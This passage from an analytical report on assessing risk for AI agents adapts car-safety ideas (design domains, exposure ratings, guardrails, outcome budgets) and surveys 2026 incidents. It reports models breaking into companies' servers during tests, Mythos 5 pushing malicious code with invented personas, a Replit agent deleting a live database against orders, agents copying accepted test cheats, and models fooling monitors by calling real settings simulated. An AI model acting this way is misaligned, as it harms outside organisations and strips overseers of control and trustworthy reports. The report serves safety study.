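*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini models had entered the servers of three companies in May 2026. The testing company Irregular had apparently misconfigured a cybersecurity test, and the models reached the open web. They reportedly retrieved no information from the companies' systems. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked a company during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

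These cases are connected, because Irregular also built the exercises in which the Claude models reached the internet, so they should not be counted as independent confirmations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* accordingly treats the Claude incidents as a problem in the supply of evaluations and not as four independent model failures. It is right about the connection, since one company's mistake can recur in every test it builds, but this does not explain why the models carried on. Separating the supplier's mistake from the model's own behaviour in the Gemini case would take transcripts and replays like those Anthropic used.

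### When internet access was deliberate

In a British case, agents had internet access by design rather than through a faulty connection. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

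This is one of the few cases with a proper denominator.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. The average share of runs across all models would give a rating of E3, but the share for Mythos 5 alone would give E4. Finding no cases among the other five models is weak evidence of safety, because a true rate of 6 per cent would still produce no cases in 44 runs about 7 per cent of the time.

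Human error also played some part. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge couldn't be solved within its scope. But AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Counting the runs means treating them all as separate trials, even though the first agent had changed the situation the later ones faced.

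### Agents that create the situation for one another

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and analysis in writing before running it.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if its code produced the wrong answer the test expected.

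Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. When they could open a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated. When the record held only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. A developer who tested agents one at a time would therefore have measured less than a tenth of the cheating rate among agents who saw the accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, where honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

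In the hospital example, a fault led the agent into a dangerous situation. Here, seeing another agent cheat is the situation that leads an agent to cheat, which then puts others in the same situation. Suppose 1 per cent of agents cheat, independently of one another, and each agent has six neighbours. About 6 per cent of agents then have a cheating neighbour, which is an exposure rating of E3. If 10 per cent cheat, about 47 per cent have a cheating neighbour, which is E4. Because exposure and failure rate raise each other, an analyst cannot measure one, hold it fixed and multiply it by the other.

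Neighbouring agents may cheat for a shared reason, so the comparison between 44 and 2 per cent does not by itself prove that they copied each other. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which every agent saw the same cheat and only its label changed. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied it. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

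The spread also had limits. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. The gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted, and much less well afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, and it reported the faulty test every time.

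Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one broken test. In one experiment without a planted cheat, a third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the team's shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The numbers would probably differ in a hospital or an office, but teams there also ordinarily keep a shared record, and tests of a single agent leave it out.

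### Models that take their surroundings for a test

Measurements made before release are also weakened because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. People usually worry that it will behave better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

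In the simulated exercises, recognising the simulation seemed to make the models behave worse. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs, and in the other 24 per cent it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

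The effect on a measured failure rate depends on how often the model takes its surroundings for a test. If it does so in a share q of runs, fails at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others, its overall failure rate is

qa + (1 − q)b

The table uses invented rates. It assumes that the model recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 1 per cent of real sessions for tests.

| Type of model | a | b | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
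|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless when it assumes a test | 35% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.35% |
| Careful when it assumes a test | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 5.0% |

The test result is ninety times the true rate for the first model and less than a third of the true rate for the second, so either result would mislead an analyst who applied it to real use.

The first model's result also depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure. If the model mistook 20 per cent of real sessions for tests, its failure rate in use would be 7 per cent. The incidents show that models can make this mistake. When Anthropic replayed the research model's long deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded in 75 per cent of replays that it was a simulation. Anthropic suspects that training contributes, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it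 is unsure. If so, whether a model takes its surroundings for a test also depends partly on its policy.

Correcting for q would also require a model to act on what it says about its surroundings. The research model did so, always backing off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the inserted statement was that it was simulated. With Mythos 5, extra evidence of realism at one decisive point raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous message that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

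In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran their own simulated versions of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results. The researchers recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even if the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning. This is sensible, since discarding those runs would reward models for calling a setting simulated. However, the rate of misconduct in tests still does not establish the rate in use.

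### Ordinary use and the missing denominator

AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack and its filters are on. Neither can say how likely it is. AISI (2026) says the question matters beyond testing because people increasingly let models work on long tasks without supervision.

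Agents have also done damage in ordinary use. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit had not separated live data from the data used in development, so the agent's exposure to live data would have been high whatever policy it followed. The fault lay in what it did with that data. Replit announced that it would separate the two kinds of data, which lowers the agent's exposure to live data but does not make it handle that data more safely.

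A case like this proves that something can happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the comparable sessions in which the agent left the data alone. Reporting is also selective, because people publicise a deleted database but have nothing to report when an agent notices a live system and stops. Serious cases can also stay hidden. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. The Gemini cases happened in May but became public only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026). Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI developers without a disclosed lapse, so a developer with no disclosed lapses may still have had some.

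Automatic monitoring does not fully solve this. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent when it was run without that reasoning.

Even with a very large search, the incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The review missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The wider search found the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is about one run in 69 million, whereas Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one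 in five of its runs at AISI. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model could not reach a real outside system, so the lower rate mainly reflects how rarely models had the opportunity.

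## Can limits on tools and permissions give an agent a bounded domain?

A model cannot damage an outside system that it cannot reach, whatever its policy. Engineers can therefore bound a general model's domain by restricting its tools, accounts and data, instead of predicting which situations it will enter. They can tighten these restrictions until someone can write down and check the situations that remain.

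If a situation can arise only through a certain action, reliably blocking that action makes P(S | F, π) zero for every policy π. Because the block is outside the model, it stays in place when the model is replaced, whereas a low frequency measured in tests may change. It is hard to find limits that are this reliable and still leave the agent useful.

### Micro-ODDs and external guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby assume that nobody can assure an AI component well enough for critical uses. They therefore want a simpler, conventionally engineered "guard" to check what the component does and intervene if necessary.

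In a self-driving car, a simple guard might use radar to trigger emergency braking, but it may brake too late, or too often for passengers to accept. A guard that uses AI to perceive more of the road would intervene more smoothly, but engineers would have the same trouble assuring it as they have with the system it guards.

They propose dividing driving into "micro-ODDs", small sets of conditions that each match what one simple guard can handle. In dense traffic, the guard could be the forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could be cameras that look further ahead, with non-AI software that slows the car in time. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and switches to the matching guard. If the car is in none of them, it is outside the domain it has been assured for and has to disengage.

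The scheme depends on the detector, because if it mistook a highway for a traffic jam, it would select a guard that looks only a short way ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that engineers might do it without AI. The scheme is an untested design proposal. Its micro-ODDs don't need exposure classes, since each guard has to work whenever its conditions hold, however rare they are.

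They distinguish large language models by use. If a model performs one specific function, analysts can identify the hazards and build guards for them. A medical advice system, for example, has no need for instructions on making chemical weapons, so engineers can block all such requests. For a general-purpose model, a guard lacks the necessary context. When someone asks for a text to be rewritten, there may be no way for the guard to distinguish a non-native speaker from a plagiarist.

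Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt safeguards inside the model, because these rely on the same interpretation of the world as the behaviour they are supposed to check. The Mythos 5 incident supports this doubt, because reading the model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

### Rules that a program can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, applies a similar idea to agents. It distinguishes general-purpose agents, such as ChatGPT's agent mode and Claude Code, from domain-specific ones. A general-purpose agent has broad tools for an open-ended set of tasks, while a domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks require. An airline's booking agent, for instance, can look up and cancel tickets but cannot browse the web or run programs.

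In a review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, 49 gave the agent no safety rules and 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five gave the agent rules that someone could check against its actions, and all five tested domain-specific agents. One would expect this if a fixed set of tasks and tools makes it feasible to list the rules in advance.

A "symbolic guardrail" enforces such a rule in ordinary program code outside the model. Suppose an airline agent may cancel only the customer's own tickets. Before the cancellation runs, the program checks the customer's identity against the name on the ticket. If they differ, it rejects the call and sends the model an error message explaining why. Other guardrails require the customer's confirmation, force a fixed order of steps or track where private data may go.

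Hong and colleagues examined three benchmarks: τ²-Bench for an airline agent, CAR-bench for a car's voice assistant, and MedAgentBench for an assistant that works with medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they used language models to generate one. Across the three, they judged that guardrails could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74 per cent. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks.

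They then ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with guardrails.

| Benchmark and model | Enforceable requirements | Tasks with a violation, rules in prompt only | Tasks completed, rules in prompt only | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
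| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The agents completed more tasks with guardrails in every case, although the two differences on τ²-Bench could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that when a guardrail blocks an action, the agent learns from the error message and tries a permitted approach instead of finishing with the wrong result.

With guardrails, violations fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the same program blocked and counted them. The result does not cover requirements that no program could check. These include rules against inventing information and rules that depend on interpretation, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

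Restricting the hospital agent can still let some wrong doses through. Hong and colleagues left ten of the enforceable medical requirements out of their experiment because writing them takes expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each medicine. Suppose a pharmacist supplies that knowledge and a guardrail rejects any dose outside the safe range for the patient's age and weight. If the agent would otherwise enter ten wrong doses in 10,000, and eight lie outside the range, two still get through. The guardrail makes the agent safer by stopping those eight errors, but exposure stays at E4 because a product made for hospitals has write access in most sessions.

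### Declaring the domain

A carmaker declares a domain by listing roads, weather and speeds. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, extend the idea to any computing system. They define its domain by the requirements it should meet, the constraints on its design and the context in which it should work. In their example, a network of wireless sensors has to deliver a certain number of data packets per second at a certain level of interference. An engineer can draw this domain as an area on a graph because both quantities are numbers. Weyns and Andersson add that defining the domain of a real system completely is often difficult or impossible, especially if the system learns.

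Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a domain for agents built on language models that covers physical surroundings, sensors and context, as a car's does, and adds rules about authorisation and social norms. Inside the domain, an "autonomy envelope" further limits how independently the agent may act, which tools and actions it may use, and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint. For example, a hospital could let an agent read one ward's records and draft prescriptions that only a pharmacist can release, and could stop the agent for review after twenty actions.

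Computers can exactly enforce lists of permitted tools, accounts and data, but limiting the meaning of a request is much harder. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed models to act as 21 specialised assistants, such as one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. They then asked 3,351 factual questions unrelated to the assistants' work. They asked each question plainly, and again after another model had rewritten it to resemble a request the assistant should accept.

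| Model | Relevant requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the best two of the older models already refused nearly every disguised question. But Lei and colleagues report that another disguise got Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-5 to answer a programming question outside their assigned role. Adding a reminder of the instructions after each question raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4 to 85 per cent. With the same reminder, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57 per cent of legitimate requests, down from 97 per cent.

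An agent can also become worse at staying within its domain after leaving it once, whereas a car that strays briefly onto an unsuitable road does not become worse at recognising the next one. As a human resources assistant, Llama at first refused 99.6 per cent of undisguised off-topic questions. After answering one disguised question, it refused only 53 per cent of the undisguised ones.

Most of these questions were harmless, and an off-topic answer from a bank's assistant cannot move money by itself. Engineers can therefore limit the agent's topics loosely if they strictly limit its actions, though limits on actions do not protect against harmful advice.

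### General tools reopen the domain

Strictly limiting an agent's actions also requires narrow tools. A tool for cancelling tickets does one thing, but a command line can run any program on the machine, and a browser can reach almost any service with a website. A list of allowed tools that includes a browser therefore does little to limit where the agent can act.

MedAgentBench gives some direct evidence. Hong and colleagues let the agent write its own web requests to the records system in one version and gave it eight specific tools for the same system in another, with no guardrails in either. The agent broke a rule in 39 per cent of tasks with the general requests and in 23 per cent with the specific tools. When simulated users tried to provoke violations, the rates were 78 and 62 per cent. The narrower tools reduced violations, but checking each call provided most of the protection.

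*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends restricting an agent to a list of permitted sites, enforced by the network rather than the model. An agent that copies customer data into the sales software Salesforce could reach only the customer database and Salesforce. This works well when each permitted site allows only a narrow range of actions. An email service or a public code repository is a single entry on the list, but an agent can use it to affect people anywhere.

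Labels on tools can mislead too. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive. The standard warns developers not to trust these labels unless they trust the supplier. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that a database command that begins with the word for reading data can still call a function that changes it.

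### Detecting an exit

An automated car has to notice when it leaves its domain, for instance when it starts to rain. For an agent, the simplest monitor compares every tool call with the permitted list. This check can miss exits caused by a combination of permitted actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read private records and open web pages. If it puts part of a record into a web address and opens it, it sends that data to whoever runs the site.

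Waghmare and Sufi tested a monitor that tracks what has happened in a session. Once the agent has read data, the monitor requires approval before any call that could send data to an address not on the permitted list. They applied it to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and examined 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The monitor would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule that requires approval before every change, but not before reading, would have caught 18. The monitor caught the other 11 because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak.

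The extra protection only slightly increased the number of approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, from 1,895 under the simpler rule to 1,904. These results come from replays, so they do not show what the agent or an attacker would have done after a refusal. They also leave out 18 other successful attacks because the researchers could not confidently identify the harmful action.

A monitor has to interpret the agent's surroundings as well as its actions. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, it first estimates the state of the world and then reports whether the agent is inside its domain, yes or no. If the estimate is wrong, the answer can be wrong too. For example, a hospital agent connected to the live system through an account labelled "test" in its configuration would wrongly pass the check.

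They combine this monitor with one layer that checks the plan against instructions and policies beforehand, and another that controls the actions as they happen. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works in 99 per cent of tasks, the system works in at least 97 per cent, even if the layers' failures are related. That still allows up to 30 failures in 1,000 tasks. Engineers would also need to know the three probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating them as an open problem, because the steps an agent takes are not independent and its surroundings change after release.

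### Stopping, undoing and handing over

When a car leaves its domain, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as standing still at the side of the road. The closest equivalent for an agent is to stop working. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested quitting with 12 models in 144 simulated tasks that had vague instructions and a risk of harm. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them exactly when they had to quit raised it by 0.40, and the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03.

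Under the strict instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Helpfulness fell only slightly, but the testers had chosen tasks in which carrying on was often a mistake. In ordinary work, an agent that quits whenever it cannot rule out a bad consequence might finish very little.

Stopping partway can also leave a task in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. If a hospital agent cancels a patient's old medicine and stops before it enters the new one, the patient has no prescription. The agent then has to undo what it has done, which is not possible for every action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes.

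| Class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Creating a file |
| Compensable | The agent can only make up for it | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing adequate makes up for it | Deleting the only copy of some data |

They describe a task by the share of available tools in the first two classes, and infer that at least the remaining share of an agent's steps will be hard or impossible to undo. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. If two of ten tools send messages, an agent may use them in 1 per cent of its steps or in half of them, so the figure depends on the agent's policy, as exposure does. They also advise designers to add ways to cancel actions and to put irreversible steps as late as possible, which is practical advice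 that does not depend on the figure. The hospital agent could prepare both changes as a draft and submit them together.

Even a reversible action may become irreversible later. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as reversible only if the system has saved the earlier state in full, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their experiments with files, restoring a saved copy also erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped.

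Two researchers classified 536 real tools and provisionally put 115 of them, or 21 per cent, in the class whose actions are hardest to undo. That share may be too low, because a review of 148 sampled tools moved 67 to a higher class and only six to a lower one. The reviewer was one of the two researchers and mostly approved ratings proposed by an AI.

Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be compensated for. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a screen that marks such actions before a user rolls back a task, so that the user does not expect "undo" to reverse them.

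The remaining fallback is to hand over to a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises that in high-stakes work an agent should ask or abstain instead of making a confident error. But the person may be a weak safeguard. The monitor tested by Waghmare and Sufi generated about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may also approve a harmful one.

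### Will anyone buy a narrow agent?

Restricting an agent removes part of its appeal. A company can use one general agent for programming, research and paperwork, including tasks that nobody foresaw when the company bought it. A narrow agent needs its own tools and rules for each job, which someone has to maintain. The rapid spread of Codex shows that demand for general agents is strong.

One reply is that companies usually use a general model for a narrower purpose. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that providers often limit their systems to one domain to make them cheaper and more reliable. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that partners of the Australian research agency CSIRO often arrive with a working but generic AI system and need help fitting it to their field. These sources show that narrow uses are common,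 but neither counts deployments, so they don't show that most uses are narrow.

A narrow purpose also does not ensure narrow permissions. A company may buy an agent only to write reports and still give it a browser and a command line. Working out the right limits takes effort because some exist only as professional habits. Xu and colleagues describe a project in which an audit office began with written criteria for judging financial distress. Its auditors found inconsistencies in the criteria only after working with the model.

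A compromise would be to keep the agent general but give it a new, narrow set of permissions for each task. It could have access to the payroll while it prepares salaries and lose that access when it starts on a presentation. Hong and colleagues argue that it is impractical for the user to write precise rules for every task, and that if a model writes them instead, the boundary again depends on a model's judgement.

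## What can be rated instead of exposure?

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but engineers still have to decide which hazards within those limits need the most work. Exposure ratings help car engineers make that decision. Engineers working on agents can try four methods that do not require a catalogue of situations.

| Method | What happens to exposure | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
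| Worst-case exposure | Fixed at its maximum | Severity and controllability of each event |
| Outcome budget | Absorbed into the total frequency of harm | A very large record of use in which people notice the harms |
| Capability threshold | Left out, or implied by the wording | Tests of what the model can do |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Estimated as one step in a chain of events | Expert estimates, supported by data where possible |

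### Worst-case exposure

If engineers rate every situation E4, only severity and controllability distinguish the hospital agent's hazards. The table uses invented ratings.

| Hazardous event | S | C | ASIL at E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose goes straight to the ward | 3 | 3 | D |
| Wrong dose waits until a pharmacist releases it | 3 | 1 | B |
| Agent deletes an allergy warning | 3 | 2 | C |
| Agent books a check-up a week late | 1 | 2 | A |

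The hospital can gather the evidence without knowing how anyone will use the agent. To rate controllability, for example, it could plant wrong doses in a copy of its records and count how many the staff catch.

A pharmacist's check lowers the rating for a wrong dose from D to B because it makes the harm easier to avert. Giving the agent write access in only a few sessions instead of most would not lower the rating, although it might prevent more injuries. The hospital gets credit for restricting access only if it blocks it completely, which removes the event from the list.

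Controllability can also depend on the agent's policy. Mythos 5 invented people in the AISI tests, and a hospital agent could similarly mislead the staff who check its work, for instance by marking its own entry as "checked by pharmacy". If engineers respond by assuming C3 as well, the rating depends only on severity, and every event that can injure someone gets at least ASIL B.

Assuming exposure of 100 per cent adds more testing when the true exposure is lower. To support the hospital's limit of one injured patient per 10 million sessions, testers need about 6 million fault-free sessions with exposure set to 100 per cent, 3 million at 50 per cent and 30,000 at 0.5 per cent. The assumption therefore doubles the testing for an agent that seeks access (50 per cent exposure) and multiplies it by 200 for one that does not (0.5 per cent).

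### An outcome budget for AI

An outcome budget, an idea from the quantitative risk norm for automated cars, sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm. Suppose the hospital allows serious injury in at most one in 100 million sessions. Injuries from wrong doses, deleted allergy warnings and causes nobody has thought of all count towards this limit. Leaks of patient records can be a separate class with its own limit.

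Older industries already use such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation limit of one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The Federal Aviation Administration sets this limit, not individual companies. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers' safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

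To check the budget, the hospital can count sessions without a serious injury. If the true injury rate is p per session, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

e⁻ᵖⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ (ln 20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of one in 100 million, the hospital needs about 300 million sessions without a serious injury. If one injury occurs, the total needed rises to about 474 million. A hospital with 1,000 sessions a day would take more than 800 years to reach 300 million. A thousand such hospitals would take 300 days, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

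The calculation holds only if future use resembles the sample, so exposure still affects what the evidence can show, even though it is no longer part of the requirement. Suppose the 300 million sessions come from a general product in which the agent has write access 0.5 per cent of the time, and only sessions with write access can injure anyone. The sample then contains 1.5 million relevant sessions, which support an upper limit of one injury per 500,000 such sessions. If the developer puts the same agent into a hospital-only product with write access in 60 per cent of sessions, the injury rate could be as high as one in about 830,000 sessions, 120 times the budget, and still be compatible with the evidence.

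The hospital also has to notice the injuries the agent causes. If staff trace only half of them to the agent, the hospital needs 600 million sessions. The sessions have to be independent too. If a faulty dose template affects 100 sessions at a time, 300 million sessions may provide no more evidence than 3 million independent ones.

No aircraft maker could fly 3 billion hours to prove a limit of one in a billion per hour, so engineers analyse how parts can fail and combine the failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that this approach does not transfer well to modern AI, because a neural network is hard to break into components with known failure rates. A budget for AI therefore depends more heavily on records of use. Those records come too late for a harm as large as a pandemic, since a single occurrence would already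 be a disaster.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer plans or commits to add stronger safeguards. Before release, when no record of use exists, developers can test whether a model has reached the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a capability is "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, and did not need to estimate how often anyone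 would use Astra for an attack.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control.

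A forecast can also trigger a threshold. Anthropic's research threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before says that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, though Anthropic calls that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the document assesses a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the direction of research. In February, Anthropic had already acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

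None of these thresholds includes an exposure rating, but some depend on how people use the model. Anthropic's misalignment threshold applies to systems that are "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The same model could meet this threshold in one company but not in another. Anthropic partly acknowledges this by heading the column "capability or usage threshold", but the policy does not specify how much access counts as extensive.

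The tests introduce other assumptions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for often not making clear whether they are assessing a model alone or together with its environment. A model may be able to automate an attack for an expert but not for a novice. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Suppose a model breaks into a system in 2 per cent of independent attempts. A test with ten attempts has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding. Testers who choose ten attempts are therefore making an assumption about future use, whether or not they state it.

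Many developers measure "marginal risk", the increase in risk over an existing baseline, such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk can then grow unnoticed. If each release is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, no single increase looks large, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high.

Developers also judge likelihood without giving numbers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is "unlikely" in external use compared with internal use, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is partly a claim about where dangerous situations arise, and so about exposure. A reader who takes "somewhat likely" to mean 60 per cent will expect four times as much unmitigated harm as one who takes it to mean 90 per cent.

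These thresholds are of little use for the hospital agent, because an agent that confuses two drug names lacks a capability, and Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks. The hospital could set its own threshold, for example by isolating the agent from other systems once its model can find and use a stored password in a test. It could apply this rule before it had any logs, but the rule would be the same whether the agent had write access in 0.5 per cent of sessions or in 60 per cent, so the hospital could not use it to tell which product needs more protection.

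### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment traces how an initial event could lead to harm and estimates the probability of each step. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely a sequence of failures is to damage a reactor core. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to general-purpose AI in a spreadsheet tool. When they described the tool, it was an early version in initial user testing.

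The assessors first work through a taxonomy of the system's aspects, including its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and consider what harm would become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis". It resembles worst-case exposure, but it maximises one aspect at a time and only as far as is plausible.

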